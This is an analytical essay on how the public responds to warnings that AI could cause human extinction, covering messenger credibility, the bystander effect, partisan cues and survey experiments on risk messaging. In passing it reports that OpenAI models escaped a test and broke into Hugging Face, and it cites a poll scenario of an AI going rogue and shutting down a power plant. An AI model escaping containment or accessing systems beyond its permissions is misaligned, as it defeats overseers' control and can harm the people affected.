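Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. They think a chief executive has an 80% chance of warning the public if the danger is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because warnings attract attention and investors. Hearing the warning should multiply the reader's odds by 80/60, which raises 5% to only 6.6%. Suppose they also think a particular employee has a 10% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real, and a 2% chance if it isn't. That resignation alone should multiply the original odds by five, which raises 5% to about 21%.

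These numbers are invented, and the second calculation works only if the reader picked the employee in advance. AI companies employ thousands of people. If one in a thousand would resign over a mistaken fear, a few will resign even if AI is safe, and they are the employees who make the news.

### The charge that extinction is a sales pitch

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He complains that journalists covering Jacob Coxon's resignation assumed the people who build AI must know best.

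Critics have suggested several motives for such warnings. One is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Axios notes that Evan Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that large companies were promoting fears of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. That year the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected that the open letter calling for a pause drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

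President Trump asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy," according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). He suspected a conspiracy. Anyone who thinks the warnings are good for business has to answer the same question. One possible answer is that rules that hurt every company could still favor the largest ones, as Ng feared.

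The usual reply is that some people have given up jobs to give these warnings. Coxon left Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable." Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, so the industry may have spread the idea but didn't invent it.

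This reply works better against the claim that the warnings are insincere than against Ball's argument. Ball thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth about the special genius behind AI. If so, Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong.

The warnings are also less independent than they look. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money helped people find work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The campaign group ControlAI has since sponsored an episode of the YouTube show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Someone who hears the same warning from a researcher, a think tank and a YouTube presenter may therefore not be hearing three independent opinions. Funding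 doesn't make a warning false, though, and companies can also profit from reassuring people.

### Distrusting the speaker but believing the warning

POLITICO's September 2026 poll asked whether AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, and only 26% thought so, Landymore reports. He concludes that most of the public believes these leaders, but people who don't call the warnings a stunt may be unsure.

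Most Americans distrust AI leaders in general. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% did not trust them at all and another 29% did not trust them much. Even if everyone who suspects the warnings are a marketing stunt also distrusts AI leaders, about 48% of adults distrust the leaders but don't dismiss their warnings as marketing. This figure is rough because it combines two polls.

Distrust of AI leaders may even make people more worried, since those leaders control the technology. Someone who thinks an executive is greedy and reckless has reason to fear what he does with AI, even while doubting what he says about it. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

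Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence on which messengers persuade people. In focus groups that July, conservatives and liberals used a dial to rate a script as they listened. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For new groups in August, the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with the story of how OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified and no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

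This suggests that an event can persuade people who distrust executives, but the researchers did not assign people to the scripts at random. They also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding an admission that the risk sounds like Hollywood. In the surveys in *Paper Summary*, a post on communicating AI risk to the American and Dutch public, the content also changed along with the messenger, because the materials were a video of Musk, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking and articles from Salon and Vox.

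A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a chief executive, an employee who had resigned, a university scientist or a politician. It should also include a reassuring paragraph attributed to each of them, because a reader who believes an executive's reassurance but rejects his warning isn't judging him only by his interests.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

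Many people find it hard to believe that anyone would build something they expected might kill them. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, tries to explain why someone might do so. The page accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone.

An engineer may believe that the danger is real but that quitting would barely reduce it, because another company would build the same system. If they think quitting would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 19.999%, they may prefer to keep a very large salary. Musk has given a similar reason for no longer holding back. He came to think that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and wanted to be a participant.

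Yudkowsky and Soares think other causes matter more. One is that people in the field have become used to extreme risks. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below one in 100,000. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher. Founders also tend to be optimistic about their own projects, and people who couldn't bear the danger were unlikely to start an AI company.

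The two writers also suspect that many executives accept the argument without feeling it. They cite a remark that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and they doubt that the speaker was picturing his friends dead. Here they concede part of the skeptics' point, since their suspicion implies that some executives don't fully believe what they say. They are also guessing at the private thoughts of people whose work they want to stop.

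Continuing to build AI is therefore some evidence that a person's warnings about it are insincere. This evidence is stronger for a chief executive, who can change what a company does, than for a junior engineer. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because people can be right about a danger and still act against their own advice, as a doctor who smokes does. Anyone who counts the people who stay as evidence of safety should also count Coxon and Hinton, who left, as evidence of danger.

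### Other people's calm

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in questionnaires, then sent smoke into the room through a vent in the wall. They ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |
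| Three students | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students had each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who didn't report it told the researchers they had decided it was harmless, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning. They seem to have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire.

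This is an example of the bystander effect, which can also occur because people feel less responsible when others are present. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, students talking over an intercom heard someone apparently having a seizure. They couldn't see how anyone else reacted. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

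Later research found limits to the bystander effect. Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results in 2011 and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, but by less in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later watched security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were there. A larger crowd can therefore make it more likely that someone helps, even if each person in it is less likely to.

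A reader who is alarmed by Hubinger's warning and then sees their colleagues chatting about lunch resembles the students with the smoke. But the colleagues may not have read the warning, or may have read it days ago and thought about it since. Their calm might be informative, unlike that of the actors, who had instructions to ignore the smoke. Alarm can also spread, as it did after Coxon's post.

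### Whether people misjudge each other's worry

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. For example, three students who see smoke entering a room may each be nervous but hide it while checking how the others react. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993 that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed the average student was.

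Large surveys have found that people underestimate how many others support action on climate change. In 2022, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, though Americans guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but people thought only 43% of others in their country would.

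There is little comparable evidence about AI. One hint comes from the taxi experiment in *Risk as Feelings*, where students imagining a ride with a drunk driver thought they would be more worried than the average student. But people may not be hiding much worry about AI. Most US adults in Rethink Priorities' polling worried little about it, so a colleague who looks calm probably is. People may instead misjudge each other's beliefs, not realizing that a calm colleague also thinks extinction is possible.

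Pollsters could check whether people misjudge each other's concern about AI and human survival by asking them how concerned they are, then what share of Americans they think are concerned. If the average guess were 40% when the true figure is 73%, people would be underestimating each other's concern. If it were 90%, they would be overestimating it, which is possible after weeks of headlines about a public panic. Pollsters could then tell a random half of the respondents the true figure to see whether it changes how worried they are or what they do.

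### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for dealing with bad events. Elke Weber applied a version of this idea, called the finite pool of worry, to climate change in 2006. Under this hypothesis, when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others, even if those other dangers haven't changed.

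Weber's evidence included a study of farmers in Argentina. A forecast of dry weather made them more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risks were the same. The 2008 financial crisis seemed to have a similar effect in the United States, where the share of people who thought there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, according to Pew. But Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz followed a group of Americans over this period and found little connection between local economic conditions and shifts in their beliefs about climate change. They thought signals from political leaders were a better explanation.

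The COVID-19 pandemic was a stronger test because it gave nearly everyone a new worry at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that the respondents' concern about climate change had not fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported in 2023 that attention to climate change dropped during the pandemic, but worry about climate change and worry about COVID-19 tended to rise and fall together. Attention therefore seems to be more limited than worry.

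This difference affects how to read polls about AI. When a poll asks for only two issues, as the one Jain describes did, a voter who picks health care and inflation may be as frightened of AI as before. Similarly, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many of those who gave "other priorities" as an objection argued that other threats were more imminent. That ranks the threats, but it doesn't necessarily mean that worrying about the others made them worry less about AI.

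### Jobs, children and data centers

People have acted on some worries about AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Parents have sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who talked to chatbots. The research project Data Center Watch counted 142 groups in 24 states opposing data centers by early 2025. It found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in under a year.

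In the summer Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 61% expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years and 58% expected it to harm employment. Earlier in the year, 29% of respondents, or about four in ten of those with work, worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. In an April Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt US job creation and 21% thought it helped (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). Young adults' concern about AI has kept rising (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

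Large shares of Americans also tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival, so how common a fear is doesn't fully explain whether people act on it. Someone who opposes a data center knows where it will be, which officials can reject it and when the vote is. Striking writers could stop work until the studios agreed to terms. Nobody has an equally clear way to prevent human extinction, so efficacy, the belief that one's actions can make a difference, explains why people act on some fears and not others better than a finite pool of worry does.

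In a test of messages with 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This could be a reason for campaigners to talk about jobs, or it could mean that nobody has yet suggested a convincing way to act on extinction risk.

Worry about present harms doesn't appear to crowd out worry about future ones, and an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no sign that worry about future harms distracts people from present ones. But a campaign against one kind of harm doesn't necessarily address the other. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centers and fear of extinction as two distinct channels. A town that persuades a company to build its data center elsewhere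 protects its water supply but doesn't slow AI. Even so, participants in the first round of tests by Engagious supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people can support rules that might prevent extinction without fearing it.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about what supporters should think. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested these cues experimentally, using Donald Trump's habit of taking both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he supported. For someone with little time to study a subject, following a trusted politician is a shortcut much like trusting an expert.

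On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and compared it to the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia, Geo News reports. The comparison grouped fear of AI with claims that many of his supporters already rejected.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. Between 2023 and June 2025, however, Republicans' concern fell by nine points while Democrats' concern grew. In an earlier survey, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. By May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, according to Axios (2026). Axios suggests that Trump's support for AI may have reassured Republicans, and that younger voters, who lean left, fear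 for entry-level jobs.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the latest figure, from a poll taken in the week after Trump's posts.

| Poll | Question | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
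| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| POLITICO/Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov, published September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
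| YouGov, 18 to 21 September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The 24-point gap in the last row doesn't establish that Trump's dismissal worked. The question covers every kind of AI risk and the figures count only people who chose "very serious," so the wording may explain much of the difference. POLITICO's poll was also already under way when he posted. In YouGov's longer comparison, the gap opened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives became calmer. Trump may have prevented a similar rise among conservatives, or his enthusiasm for AI may have made liberals more suspicious of it. Showing his post to a random half of a sample before asking about extinction would separate his influence from everything else that changed.

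So far the parties disagree less about whether AI could destroy humanity than about what to do about it. Landymore reports that those who were almost certain it would were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. But 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

Republicans haven't followed Trump on everything. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 53% to 58% between early spring and summer 2026, and their opposition to local data centers rose from 39% to 54%. They also hear from other leaders, such as Pope Leo XIV. An Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many in Republican states, found strong agreement with his statement that AI must be designed for the human good. Some conservative men in Engagious focus groups shared Trump's concern that nothing would restrain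 China if the United States restrained itself, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

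## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Experiments that test warnings about AI have produced results that can look contradictory. Headlines about catastrophe make AI seem more dangerous, and a single article can raise readers' estimates of the chance of human extinction by several percentage points. But when Americans compared messages about AI by how much each would motivate them to act, the ones about extinction came last.

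### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim, which they call the distraction hypothesis, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their predictions in advance.

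Three groups each read five headlines and the opening lines of the articles. One group read about catastrophe, one about present harms and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. People then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

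The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Reliable after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
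| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
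| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would look true by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The extinction headlines don't appear to have distracted people from present harms. Only one rating of those harms fell, in May, and the drop didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. In February, the catastrophe headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. These results fit the argument in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that different fears about AI tend to reinforce each other.

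The effect on beliefs about catastrophe was small. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a person can think AI is capable of harm without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after their first experiment, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The rise they report is in perceived capability, not in how likely people thought a catastrophe was within ten years.

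In June, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of present harms and catastrophe about equally. This looks like scope neglect, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction above a harm already rated eight or nine.

Participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, so they didn't have to worry less about one in order to worry more about another. Newspapers and legislatures do have to choose, because front-page space and hearing time are limited. The experiments are good evidence that extinction headlines don't make readers complacent about present harms, but they don't show how editors, politicians or donors divide their attention.

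### Choosing the best and worst message

In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling, then repeat this with other sets. They have to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call all of them convincing.

Suppose ten people each see the same four messages about AI. A simple way to score each message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it.

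| Message about | Seen | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 10 | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Inequality | 10 | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 10 | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

With this method, two choices reveal a person's preference in five of the six possible pairs of messages. Someone who picks jobs as best and extinction as worst has ranked every pair except children against inequality. But the scores always add up to zero, because every set has one best and one worst. The table would look the same if all four messages became twice as persuasive, so a message in last place could still be a very good one.

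In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used MaxDiff to test which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so they saw each message three or four times.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

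The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction complicates the explanation that people ignore large, distant threats. A weapon that kills a million people is no more part of most Americans' daily lives than a rogue AI, but it is easier to picture, and people already know that governments can do something about weapons.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could substantially lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" pulled down the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Different messages about extinction, perhaps including one about a real incident, might also have scored better.

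The test measured what people thought would make them act, not what they did. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore worry people more effectively than it gets them to write to Congress. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue for the campaign strategy that the test supports. This doesn't mean the ranking is wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

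### What one article does to an estimate

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risk, has tested news items by asking people the same questions before and after they read or watch one. In the first round, which began in December 2022 and included 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

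In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item. This time it also asked how concerned they were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
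| *The Economist* | About 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | About 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 4 | 0.9 |

Risk estimates and concern didn't always rise together. The Fox News video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did, but raised concern only half as much. The article by Barten and Yampolskiy did the reverse. With 50 people per item, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

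The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that messages about AI risk are more effective when they come from trusted sources. More than 80% of participants had at least some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the messages also differed in content, length and who was speaking, so trust may not be why some were more effective.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports much smaller effects. In the main survey, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read a short argument for AI risk and estimated it again. Their estimates rose by only about 1.3 percentage points on average. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

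The researchers also included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Some real arguments did no better than one unrelated to danger, and how compelling people found an argument poorly predicted whether it raised their estimates. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

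Arguments about ordinary human processes going out of control, such as AI speeding up events or giving people catastrophic tools, raised estimates most. Arguments that treated AI as a new and more capable species did less well. The argument that experts are worried did worst. It included experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction, while participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. One reader of the results suggested that the 5% figure had anchored participants and lowered their estimates. If so, Hubinger's "more than 10%" could reassure a reader who had been thinking of 30%.

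Counterarguments may matter more than any of this. In a first round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Later rounds left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The sample was tiny, but people outside an experiment usually hear objections too, as they did when President Trump supplied one within a week of Coxon's resignation.

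### Answers that please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants. Someone who answers a question about extinction, watches a video about AI wiping out humanity, and then gets the same question can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* polled people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who was also one of the two researchers. The average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The poll was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it.

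Asking people whether a message changed their mind is even riskier. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are far more dramatic than any result from the controlled experiments. People may also say they are more concerned out of politeness to someone who has just explained a danger to them.

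Demand effects may be less of a problem in experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's, where each person sees only one set of headlines and doesn't know what the other groups read. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated several survey experiments and told some participants what the researchers expected to find. This barely changed the results. But participants in a before-and-after test see the question twice, and without a control group researchers can't tell how much their answers would have changed anyway.

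Asking people the same question twice can also hide a real change in their views, because some want to appear consistent. The best design would include one group that answers only after reading the message, and another that answers twice but reads about something else.

### Fear, hope and support for rules

A message that makes people think extinction is more likely isn't always the best at making them want regulation. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read one of three articles or none. All three explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe by being misused or getting out of control. One described only the dangers, another emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

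The frightening article raised the perceived risk most. After reading it, 9% of people called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. The frightening article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no reliable difference between them. Average support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because readers found it more credible and thought regulation would work. That agrees with the research on fear appeals, in which messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective.

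Johanna warns that she tested many things without firm predictions. She also used only one article for each emotion, so another difference between the articles could explain the results.

Policy support is also high already, so even a very good message can't add much to it. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

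People can support rules against rogue AI without preferring messages about it. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. About 70% supported them if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Concern for children may be more likely to bring people to a meeting, but these figures don't show that it makes them more willing to punish companies.

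In an experiment in the same survey, people learned a congressional candidate's party and one of their positions, then said whether this information made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Toscano and Stone advise readers not to take these reports of changed votes literally, but the random assignment makes the direction of the effect more credible. None of the positions tested mentioned extinction.

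In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives reluctantly accepted government action after hearing about present and future dangers. They were more receptive to specific rules, such as a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules. Both groups were unimpressed by an optimistic script that promised great improvements in health, food and the economy.

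Messages about AI can also succeed at something other than informing people. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Videos with a populist message about AI and jobs raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the report a party messaging document, and the experiments did measure support for a party, not concern about AI. In Blue Rose's polling, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

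### Videos, personal stories and chatbots

In the Existential Risk Observatory's first round, videos raised awareness more than articles did. But the videos and articles also differed in content, so the format may not have been the cause. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* reports a stricter test on a different subject. People received a story as an AI-generated video, a long text with images, a plain long text or a short text. The video affected feelings and policy preferences no more than the plain long text did, and all three longer versions had more effect than the short one. The Observatory also found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, so a headline may have little effect simply because it is short.

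Personal stories may help too. For the simulations in *The As-If Machine*, people worked with an AI for six or seven minutes to write a story about their own lives. One of the comparison groups also wrote with an AI, but on an unrelated subject, to check that any effect didn't come from the conversation alone. Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe, so they show only that the technique is worth trying on that subject.

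Conversations with chatbots can change strongly held beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that discussing a conspiracy theory with a chatbot reduced people's belief in it by about 20% on average. *Just the Facts* (2026) continues this research with one experiment in which 903 people took part. Such a conversation lowered belief by about 9 points among those with less trust in generative AI and 12 points among those with more, a difference that could be due to chance.

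Unlike an article, a chatbot could answer each reader's own objection to a warning about AI. But it could argue just as fluently that the danger is imaginary, so researchers would have to test both versions to find out whether people were responding to the evidence or just to a persuasive chatbot. It is also odd for an AI company's product to tell people that AI companies might kill them, and readers might reasonably wonder who wrote its instructions.

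### Why extinction messages can work and still come last

The table groups the main results by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Hoes and Gilardi | AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Belief | Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Estimates of extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points |
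| Belief | AI Impacts | Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points |
| Worry | Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points out of 10 |
| Policy support | Johanna | All three articles raised support for regulation, and the frightening one did most for a pause |
| Priority | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% |
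| Action | Trippenbach and colleagues | Existential risk came last of six themes |
| Action | Johanna | Frightening and hopeful articles slightly raised people's intention to read or talk about the risk |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each message was compared with. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition on AI without reading any message, 8% after reading one about extinction and 12% after reading one about jobs. An experiment comparing the extinction message with no message would show that it works, while a MaxDiff test of the two messages would rank it below the jobs message. Both results would be correct. A campaigner with room for only one message would choose jobs, but someone deciding whether to mention extinction at all would learn more from the comparison with no message.

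The experiments also measure different steps toward action. A reader can raise their risk estimate from 10% to 15%, want stricter rules and still think a message about their children is more likely to get them to act. The Argument's poll found the same gap between believing in the extinction risk and ranking AI as a top issue.

In the Engagious groups, a story about AI escaping a test made catastrophe plausible to people who had dismissed it. This also seems to contradict the MaxDiff ranking, but the groups' script covered jobs, children and data centers, then the break-in at Hugging Face, before turning to catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages separately, before the break-in. Worries about AI don't seem to displace each other, so a campaign could use present harms to get people's attention and still tell them about extinction.

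The evidence is weakest on how people prioritize AI risk and whether they act on it. The Harvard survey didn't ask people to rank extinction against other issues. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the three kinds of rating and doesn't discuss the signatures. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registered plan for an experiment in June 2026, includes a real choice about whether to sign up for training, but the training would protect a person's career rather than humanity.

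### How long the effects last

Nearly all these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the message, before people had time to forget it or hear counterarguments. The Existential Risk Observatory says it examined only short-term effects. A rise of nine percentage points in someone's estimate could disappear within days.

Studies of other subjects suggest that part of the effect would last. In 2018 Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported that reading a newspaper opinion piece shifted people's policy views. About half of the shift remained after ten days, and most of that half remained after a month. The effect of Costello's conversations about conspiracy theories showed no sign of fading after two months. Those conversations responded to each person's own reasons, which may be why the effect lasted.

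Opinions about AI may also revert more easily than opinions about taxes, because many people have barely thought about AI. Changing the answer format can lower the median estimate from 2% to one in 30 million, so a shift after one article may not reflect a stable belief. But people hear about AI constantly, and each new story could revive a worry that had faded.

People could go on believing that AI poses a serious risk without continuing to treat it as a priority. To test this, researchers could contact the same people a month later and ask which issues matter most to them, without mentioning the earlier article. If extinction warnings had raised people's estimates of the risk but not its rank among those issues, that would suggest the warnings change beliefs without changing priorities.

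### Did the warnings of September 2026 mobilize people?

In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and that building one around extinction might backfire. Ten months later Coxon's post reached far more people than any of these experiments could.

Awareness had clearly grown. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans name AI, without prompting, when asked for three events that could cause human extinction within a century:

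| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, latest survey | 34% |

Each survey had about 300 participants, so the latest rise is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. But the participants came from an online research panel and may follow technology more closely than other Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory cautions against giving the 34% itself much weight and suggests that the summer's incidents and faster AI progress caused the increase. The figures aren't enough to separate the effects of those developments from the effect of the warnings about extinction.

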